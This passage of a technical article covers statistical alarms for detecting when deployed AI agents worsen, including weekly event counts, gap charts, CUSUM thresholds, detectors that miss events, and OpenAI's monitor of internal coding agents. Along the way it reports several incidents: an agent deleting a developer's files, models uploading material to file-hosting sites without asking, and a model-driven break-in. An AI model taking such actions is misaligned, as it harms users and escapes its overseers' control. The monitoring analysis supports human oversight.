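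For the service with 100,000 sessions a week, $\mu$ is 1 in normal times and 5 after the bad update. The operator picks a count that normal weeks seldom reach:

| Alarm at | False alarm about every | Average wait after a rise to 5 a week | Average wait after a rise to 2 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more events | 12 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 4 or more events | 1 year | 1.4 weeks | 7 weeks |
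| 5 or more events | 5 years | 1.8 weeks | 19 weeks |

A change that would take a century to show up in the pass rate takes less than two weeks to show up in the count. Smaller changes are still hard to detect. With the alarm set at four events, a doubling in the event rate goes unnoticed for seven weeks on average, and about 14 users lose data in that time.

The usual textbook limit is $\mu + 3\sqrt{\mu}$ (Ontario Tech University, *statistical quality control tipsheet*), which comes to 4 here because the expected count $\mu$ is 1. It relies on the normal approximation, which works best when the expected count is at least 4 to 6 (Levinson, 2012, *Are Your Attribute Control Charts Obsolete?*). The Poisson chance of more than four events is 0.37%, nearly three times the 0.135% for normally distributed data. If an operator also treats exactly four events as an alarm, the chance of an alarm rises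 to 1.9%. Spreadsheets have a Poisson function, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

The Poisson distribution also assumes that events happen independently. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. In a weekly count, this is one event. If one customer's misconfigured account leads to deletions in six sessions, the operator should probably count those as one event too, or a single cause will look like a sixfold rise.

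Weekly counts are of little use to a small operator. The example agent has 1,400 sessions a week, so at a rate of one deletion per 100,000 sessions it would average 0.014 deletions a week, or one every 500 days. Any sensible limit is then below 1, so every deletion sets off the alarm. Pooling the counts of several agents that use the same model and tools would help, if they have the same opportunities to delete data.

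### Sessions between events

The operator can also record how many sessions pass from one event to the next. This makes it possible to check for a change as soon as an event happens, without waiting for the end of the week. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts, calls this a G chart. If $\bar{x}$ is the average gap, the limits are

$$\bar{x} \pm 3\sqrt{\bar{x}(\bar{x}+1)}.$$

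On a G chart of the number of sessions between deletions, a rate of one deletion in 100,000 sessions gives an upper limit of about 400,000 sessions. The calculated lower limit is negative, so the chart sets it to zero. No gap can be shorter than zero, so these limits can signal only an improvement. In the chapter's example of 2,193 births, 16 babies had signs of oxygen deprivation, and a signal would require at least 518 births in a row without a case. The chapter recommends keeping a chart of proportions next to the G chart to detect deterioration.

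An operator who mainly wants to detect deterioration can calculate a lower limit from the Poisson distribution instead. The last $r$ gaps fit into $g$ sessions only if at least $r$ events occur in those sessions, so the Poisson formula with $\mu = gp$ gives the chance of this happening. The limits below each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per event.

| What the operator measures | Alarm if shorter than | Chance of an alarm at 5 in 100,000 |
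|---|---|---|
| The latest gap | 1,000 sessions | 5% |
| The latest three gaps together | 43,600 sessions | 37% |
| The latest five gaps together | 128,000 sessions | 76% |

The last column applies once all the gaps come from after the rise. A single gap is weak evidence because random events often fall close together. Five gaps are much stronger evidence, and after the rise they take only about a week to collect.

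Wheeler, a quality-control consultant, gives an example in which one short gap between spills was enough to raise an alarm. The chart converted each gap into a spill rate, and the last gap was short enough to push the rate above the upper limit. An ordinary chart of counts raised no alarm. But these spills were unusually regular, with an average rate of 1.77 and a typical difference of only 0.42 between one rate and the next. Independent events would vary far more, so a single short gap is unlikely to be as informative for an agent.

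Measuring gaps in days also works if traffic is steady. But if the number of sessions doubles, the days between events will halve even though the agent is no more likely to delete data. Another option is a CUSUM on individual sessions, which *SPC Charts for Rare Events* describes as powerful but very sensitive to its settings.

### A detector that misses half the events

All of these calculations assume that the operator learns about every deletion. If the detector catches only a share $s$ of them, the chance that a session produces a recorded event is $sp$, and the rule of three becomes

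$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{sn}.$$

The table compares a perfect detector with one that misses half of the events at random.

| | Catches every event | Misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sessions needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Recorded events a week, before and after the rise | 1 and 5 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Average wait after the rise, alarm at 4 events a week | 1.4 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
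| Sessions needed to record five gaps after the rise | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Deletions that someone can review | All | Half |

The operator can recover some of the lost speed by basing the weekly alarm on the recorded rate of 0.5 events a week. A threshold of three events then gives a false alarm about every 16 months and detects the rise in 2.2 weeks on average.

A constant miss rate slows the alarm but leaves the comparison between weeks valid, since the recorded count still rises fivefold. A changing miss rate is worse. If a new version of the detector misses 10% of events instead of 50%, the recorded count rises by 80% with no change in the agent. If the agent deletes data twice as often but the detector catches half as large a share of the deletions, the recorded count stays the same.

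### Reviewing one event or alarming on the rate

A deletion raises the questions of whether to investigate it and whether the agent now deletes data more often than before. Only the second question needs a statistical threshold, because a few extra deletions could be chance. A single confirmed deletion has done harm even if the rate hasn't changed, so without waiting for a second case, someone has to restore the data, tell the user, and find out why the agent was able to delete it.

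Suppose the example agent deletes a customer's records within 100 days of an update. The chance of at least one deletion in those 20,000 sessions is 18% at the old rate of 1 in 100,000, and 63% at a rate of 5 in 100,000. The deletion is weak evidence that the update made the agent worse, but the operator may still want to revoke, that same day, the agent's permission to delete records.

Immediate review requires a trigger with few false alarms, because the share of alarms that are real falls quickly as events become rarer. A logged delete command with no matching approval is a better trigger than a judge's grade.

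OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a process for handling single cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but that complex cases will take longer. One of the first reports covers models that uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January. Two cases are too few to estimate a trend reliably, but OpenAI still investigated and published them.

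Operators can combine both decisions by sorting events into severity levels, each with its own response. For unauthorized deletions, the levels might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Single case | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The data are gone for good | Review at once, and pause the agent if it could happen again | Usually too few cases for an alarm |
| Moderate | The operator restores the data from a backup | Review within a day | Weekly count or sessions between events |
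| Low | Software blocks the attempt | Read a random sample | Weekly count |

Low-severity events, such as blocked deletion attempts, are more common than severe ones, such as successful deletions, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. They are a useful early warning only if both kinds of event have the same causes, which an operator with few severe cases can't easily check.

### OpenAI's alert counts

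*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's March 2026 account of a much larger system, a monitor that reviews sessions of the company's internal coding agents and gives suspicious ones a severity level. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level.

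A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Even at an hour per alert, one person could review them all. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for about one trajectory in 30,000. The rate of real problems at that level could be lower, because of the tests and any false alarms, or higher, because of missed cases.

Moderate alerts are common enough for a weekly alarm, averaging about 46 a week. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, an alarm set at 67 would go off falsely about once in nine years. It would detect a 50% rise, to 69 a week, in about 60% of weeks. But if half of the alerts come from deliberate tests, doubling the number of tests in one week would also raise the expected count to 69. Test sessions therefore need to be labeled so that they can be excluded from the count.

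The zero at the highest level is harder to interpret. With 30 million independent trajectories, the rule of three gives these upper limits:

| Share of highest-severity cases the monitor catches | 95% upper limit on their rate | Cases that rate would produce in 30 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| Half | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

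OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic, so nobody can tell which row applies. A severe case that the monitor rated as moderate would also count as a miss here, unless a reviewer corrected the rating. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees probably notice the more obvious cases, so the monitor may do worse on the rest.

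The count of zero still makes it very unlikely that severe behavior was both frequent and easy to recognize in those sessions. But it covers only the models and tasks of those five months. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI later described the break-in at Hugging Face as its most severe model-driven activity of this kind to date. The models responsible were being evaluated, not doing internal coding work, so the break-in doesn't contradict the March count. An operator who starts using an agent for a new kind of work should start a new count of clean sessions.

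## How is the threshold chosen and tested?

For any threshold, the operator of the example agent can now estimate how often it will give a false alarm and how long it will take to detect a given fall. To choose a threshold, they can rate how much harm each kind of error does, or decide how many false alarms the team can handle and accept the resulting detection delay.

### Pricing the errors

Let $q$ be the probability, before anyone looks at today's score, that the agent has a fault. Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of today's result if there is a fault divided by its probability if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the result are

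$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times L.$$

An alarm risks the cost of a needless investigation, $C_{\text{false}}$, and silence risks the cost of a miss, $C_{\text{miss}}$. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence is higher, that is, when $P(\text{fault} \mid \text{result}) \times C_{\text{miss}} > P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{result}) \times C_{\text{false}}$. Substituting the odds gives

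$$L > \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If $q$ is 1% and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 99/50, or about 2. The operator should raise an alarm once the day's result is twice as likely with a fault as without one. The probability of a fault at that threshold is only 2%, so nearly all borderline alarms will be false, and they are worth raising only because a miss is so much worse.

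For a fault that lowers the example agent's pass rate to 85%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 on a day with 26 failures and 2.9 on a day with 27. The threshold is therefore 27 failures. An unchanged agent reaches it on 6.7% of days, or about 24 times a year.

Both inputs are guesses. The table gives the threshold for other values and, in brackets, the share of normal days that would set off the alarm.

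| Chance of a fault, $q$ | Miss costs 10 times as much | 50 times | 250 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35 failures (0.08%) | 32 failures (0.5%) | 28 failures (4.3%) |
| 1% | 30 failures (1.6%) | 27 failures (6.7%) | 23 failures (27%) |
| 10% | 25 failures (14%) | 22 failures (35%) | 18 failures (72%) |

A tenfold error in $q$ moves the threshold by about five failures, or 2.5 points of the score, which can change the number of false alarms by a factor of ten or more. If the operator believes $q$ is 1% when it is actually 0.1%, and a miss really is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the average loss from errors is roughly double what the right threshold would give. The opposite mistake raises the average loss by about two thirds.

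Past incidents give a rough value for $q$. An agent with two lasting faults a year, each unnoticed for two days, has an undetected fault on about 1% of days. The harm from a miss is harder to estimate. A ratio of 50 might suit a single check before a release, where a missed fault could stay for months. A daily check runs again the next day, so a miss may add only one more day at 85%, or ten extra failed sessions. If an investigation is as bad as five failed sessions, the ratio is 2 and the threshold rises to 34 failures. That ratio is too low, because the next day's check may miss the fault too.

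Applying the rule to each day separately also ignores evidence from earlier days. After a day with 26 failures, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to 1.8%. If the operator uses 1.8% as the next day's $q$, 25 failures are enough for an alarm. Shiryaev's detector updates the probability this way and also allows for new faults.

### Setting a budget instead

A team that can't justify a figure for either cost may still know that it can properly investigate two false alarms a year. It can then choose the threshold that produces two a year and see how much delay results.

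Suppose the example agent's daily scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points over four normal weeks, instead of the 2.1 that the coin-toss formula predicts. The variance is then about 1.4 times as large as for independent sessions. With that correction, a CUSUM tuned to a pass rate of 87% gives roughly these results:

| False alarms a year | Alarm height | Average delay after a fall to 87% | Extra failed sessions before the alarm |
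|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 | 3.3 days | 20 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.7 days | 28 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.7 days | 34 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.7 days | 40 |

Every row of the budget implies a trade-off between investigations and failed sessions. Suppose the agent has two such faults a year. Cutting false alarms from four a year to two avoids two investigations but adds about 12 failed sessions, or six per investigation avoided. Cutting them from two to one adds another 12 failed sessions but avoids only one investigation. A team that chooses two a year is therefore acting as if avoiding an investigation were worth between six and 12 failed sessions. If that seems unreasonable for its business, for example because a failed session means a wrong payment, it has picked the wrong row.

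For most operators, the budget is the better starting point because they can check the number of false alarms against the team's calendar, while a tenfold error in $q$ could go unnoticed for years. The cost rule is more useful for comparing responses. If a needless rollback costs ten times as much as a needless review, a rollback should require a likelihood ratio ten times as large.

### A complete design

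Here is one way to put the pieces together for the example agent.

The smallest drop that matters is three points, which means six more failed sessions a day. The team would investigate a drop of that size but leave a one-point drop for the quarterly review. The team accepts at most two false alarms a year that need a person's time.

The baseline comes from four whole weeks, or 5,600 sessions, without known outages. The pass rate over that period was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The baseline stays fixed until someone reviews the agent and approves a new baseline. The standard error of the four-week average is about half a point, and there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that 90% is too high by that much or more. An overestimate of half a point would raise false alarms from two a year to about five, so the operator should recalculate the baseline after another two months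 of normal data.

The main detector is the CUSUM from the table with an alarm height of 6.5. It would detect a collapse more slowly than necessary, so a second check runs every six hours and counts failures in the last 50 sessions. An earlier version of this check paged someone at 14 failures. With the extra noise in this baseline, that limit could cause a false page about every three months. Raising it to 17 reduces false pages to about one every four years, and the check still catches a fall in the success rate to 60% about four times in five.

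| Signal | False alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM reaches 4.2 | About one a month | Software logs the date, recent changes and a sample of failed sessions, and notifies nobody |
| CUSUM reaches 6.5 | Two a year | A person reviews the agent within a working day |
| 17 failures in 50 sessions | One in four years | The on-call engineer rolls back a recent update or pauses the agent |

After a CUSUM alarm, the reviewer reads failed sessions and checks the judge and the tools. If there has been a recent update, the reviewer also runs the old and new versions on the 200-task probe set, four times each. The difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the operator rolls back whenever the new version scores at least two points lower, a true three-point fall leads to a rollback 83% of the time, and an unchanged agent is rolled back 3% of the time. Two false alarms a year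 would then cause a needless rollback about once in 17 years. The probe set can miss a fault that affects only unusual sessions, so the reviewer has to be free to overrule it. Rolling back is impossible if the model's provider made the change and no longer offers the old version. The operator may then have to send some requests to people until there is a fix.

In its guide, AWS recommends a different grading scheme, based on the type of anomaly. Performance anomalies start an automated investigation, behavioral ones go to a person, and security-relevant ones are escalated directly. The two schemes can be used together, since one unauthorized deletion should reach a person at once, whatever the CUSUM value. The guide gives no numbers for any of the three routes.

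Google sells a detector that also follows a light check with a more intensive one. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a statistical pass that scans all traffic for unusual sessions and a language model that then examines those in depth. In the article's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the whole catalog. Every call succeeds, and no explicit rule forbids the requests. A statistical pass can flag the session as unusual, but a person or a model has to read it to decide whether it is a problem.

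### Replaying quiet periods

The simplest test is to run the alarm on old data from a period when the agent was behaving normally and count how often it goes off. This data must be separate from the data used to set the threshold, or the test will make the false alarm rate look too low. The operator also shouldn't pick normal periods by looking for flat stretches in the chart, because that removes the chance dips that cause false alarms.

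Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes a long history. By the rule of three, a replay of $T$ years without an alarm gives a 95% upper limit of $3/T$ false alarms a year. Supporting a limit of two a year therefore takes 18 months with no alarms, or about two years and four months with one. But a well-built alarm that averages two false alarms a year would fail the 18-month test 95% of the time.

A looser target is a little easier to verify. Nine months without an alarm would show that the rate is at most four a year, but an alarm that averages two a year would pass this test only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs nearly five years of quiet history, and few agents stay unchanged that long. Ten similar agents would supply five years of data in six months, if their scores are about equally noisy and their bad scores don't tend to fall on the same days.

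The noise model is easier to test at the logging level, a height of 4.2, where the CUSUM should go off about three times in three normal months. If the model were right, eight or more alarms would happen only about 1% of the time, so a count that high means the operator has underestimated the noise, and the height of 6.5 is probably too low as well. The operator can also resample whole days from the quiet period to build artificial years. This gives a precise false alarm rate for the kinds of days in the sample, but four weeks of data may not include a public holiday or a supplier outage.

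Commercial tools seem to be only starting to support replay. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who says that customers will be able to write their own anomaly rules and check their accuracy on past traffic. Google was still working on this feature in September 2026.

### Comparing identical agents

Operators can also test a threshold by comparing the agent with itself. They split live traffic at random between two copies of the same version and label one "old" and the other "new", so any alarm is false. With 100 sessions a day in each half, the "new" copy will score at least five points below the "old" one on about one day in seven. A team planning to use a five-point rule for gradual rollouts would learn this within weeks, at no risk to users.

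This test checks the random assignment, the grading and the arithmetic of the comparison. It cannot measure day-to-day variation, because both copies share the day's conditions.

The two copies of an agent used to test a threshold should differ in every way that two real versions could differ by accident. In the security tests by Bounite and Iklassov, runs of one agent that differed only in the hash seed were up to 5 points apart in attack success rate, while runs with the same seed were identical. An operator who fixed the seed for both copies would see no difference and might conclude that a two-point threshold was safe.

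### Planting faults

A replay can also measure the detection delay if the operator adds a fault of known size. To lower the example agent's pass rate from 90% to 87%, the operator picks a random date in a quiet period and changes one in 30 of the passes after that date to a fail. The CUSUM should detect this drop after 5.7 days on average. Individual delays will vary by about four days, so measuring the average to within half a day takes around 100 added faults, spread over enough history.

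Random changes are easy to detect, though, while a real fault might affect only a few users or one type of request. The operator should therefore also plant clustered failures, for example by changing every pass to a failure for a random 3.3% of users.

Simulating a fault by changing grades also leaves the judge untested. If the judge detects only half of the extra failures that a real fault causes, a true three-point fall lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the average delay grows from 5.7 days to about two and a half weeks. To test for this, the operator has to break a copy of the agent, for instance by removing a tool or lowering its reasoning effort. The operator then runs the copy on test tasks or saved requests and has the judge grade the results.

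Bounite and Iklassov compared two ways of testing a defense by planting a three-point change in the attack success rate. When they averaged runs over six random tool orders with the defense and six without, their test detected the change in all 2,000 repetitions. For the agent most sensitive to tool order, a test on single runs detected it only 29.5% of the time. Without a planted effect to reveal this low detection rate, a user of the single-run test could easily have taken a negative result as evidence that the defense did nothing.

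### Running silently

Before the alarm notifies anyone, it should run on live traffic for a while and only record what it would have done. The old alarm stays on during this time.

Eight weeks without an alarm is weak evidence about the false alarm rate. An alarm that averages two false alarms a year has a 74% chance of not going off in that time, and a badly set one that averages 12 a year has a 16% chance. The silent period can reveal faults in the data pipeline that don't appear in old data. For example, the judge may grade Friday's sessions on Monday, a logging change may drop every session from one app, or retries may count twice. The logging level is more informative because it should go off about twice in eight weeks, and someone can read those sessions to see whether the saved evidence would have been enough to reach a verdict.

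### What official texts require

The EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* chapter applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants but usually not ordinary customer-service agents. Providers must collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the law's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks". The article on monitoring sets no numeric threshold, false alarm rate or detection delay.

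The original law told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. A 2026 European Union amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027. The amendment also moved the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The monitoring article is in a different chapter from those requirements, and *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists it as applicable since August 2, 2026 to some high-risk systems in regulated products. It is unclear what providers of those systems should measure compliance against until the main requirements apply.

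Rao and colleagues' NIST report on deployed AI collects problems from workshops and published research. It sets no rules and, again, gives no threshold values. It lists how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Others said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly, which a graded response is meant to settle.

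The report also gives a good reason for the missing numbers: monitoring depends heavily on the use case. A legal minimum of 85% would be lenient for an agent that issues refunds and impossible for one that fixes hard software bugs. A template could still have each provider report the smallest drop its alarm is meant to catch, the average delay in catching it, the false alarm rate, and the tests behind these figures.

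### A published index with a fixed cutoff

Some researchers have proposed a single cutoff for many kinds of agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduces the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several language-model agents work together. The index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Response consistency makes up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination between agents 25%, and "behavioral boundaries", such as error patterns and the rate of human intervention, 20%. The first 20 interactions of a workflow serve as its baseline. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index falls below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

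Rath gives no reason for choosing 0.75, and also uses a cutoff of 0.85 for "detectable drift" and 0.70 for selecting drifted systems to study. All 847 workflows were simulated, and Rath reports neither a false alarm rate nor a detection delay for the 0.75 rule.

The strongest result in favor of the 0.75 threshold is that task success was 87.3% in stable systems (index above 0.85) and 50.6% in drifted ones (index below 0.70). This comparison leaves out systems between 0.70 and 0.85, so it would look much the same if the best cutoff were 0.72 or 0.83. The agents were also simulated, so the link between the index and task success depends on how Rath built the simulation.

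The timing raises another doubt. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and in a quarter of cases by interaction 52. A 50-interaction window ending at interaction 52 still contains 18 of the 20 baseline interactions, so either the simulated agents changed almost at once or the index was picking up noise. Noise is a serious possibility with a baseline of 20 interactions, because a 90% pass rate measured on 20 sessions has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

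The three-window rule is also unclear. If the window moves forward by one interaction at a time, neighboring windows share 49 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three windows adds almost nothing. If the windows are separate, three of them take 150 interactions, so the half of simulated workflows with 127 or fewer could never have set off the alarm.

Averaging 12 measures can hide a serious fault in one of them. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but its weight in the index is only about 0.067. If that rate went from its best possible value to its worst and nothing else changed, an index of 0.94 would fall to 0.87, still well above the cutoff of 0.75. The paper also doesn't explain how to convert raw quantities such as a chi-squared statistic to a scale from 0 to 1. Two teams could do this differently and get different values for the same agent, so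 the same cutoff would not mean the same thing for both.

In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measures of drift but state that they did not evaluate any alert threshold, false alarm rate or detection delay. One measure estimates how much each message helps to predict the reply, given what came before. It fell by about 90% when they swapped messages with others from the same conversation, so it does respond to whether a message and its reply belong together. However, it was often too noisy to use. Only 25 of 58 conversations with a language model gave a clear reading for the model's side, and they call the other readings inconclusive rather than low.

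An operator could still log either measure, since both might react to changes that a pass rate misses. The operator would have to set the cutoff using data from their own weeks without known incidents. Before a measure is used to page anyone, it should detect deliberately introduced faults that the pass rate misses or detects later.
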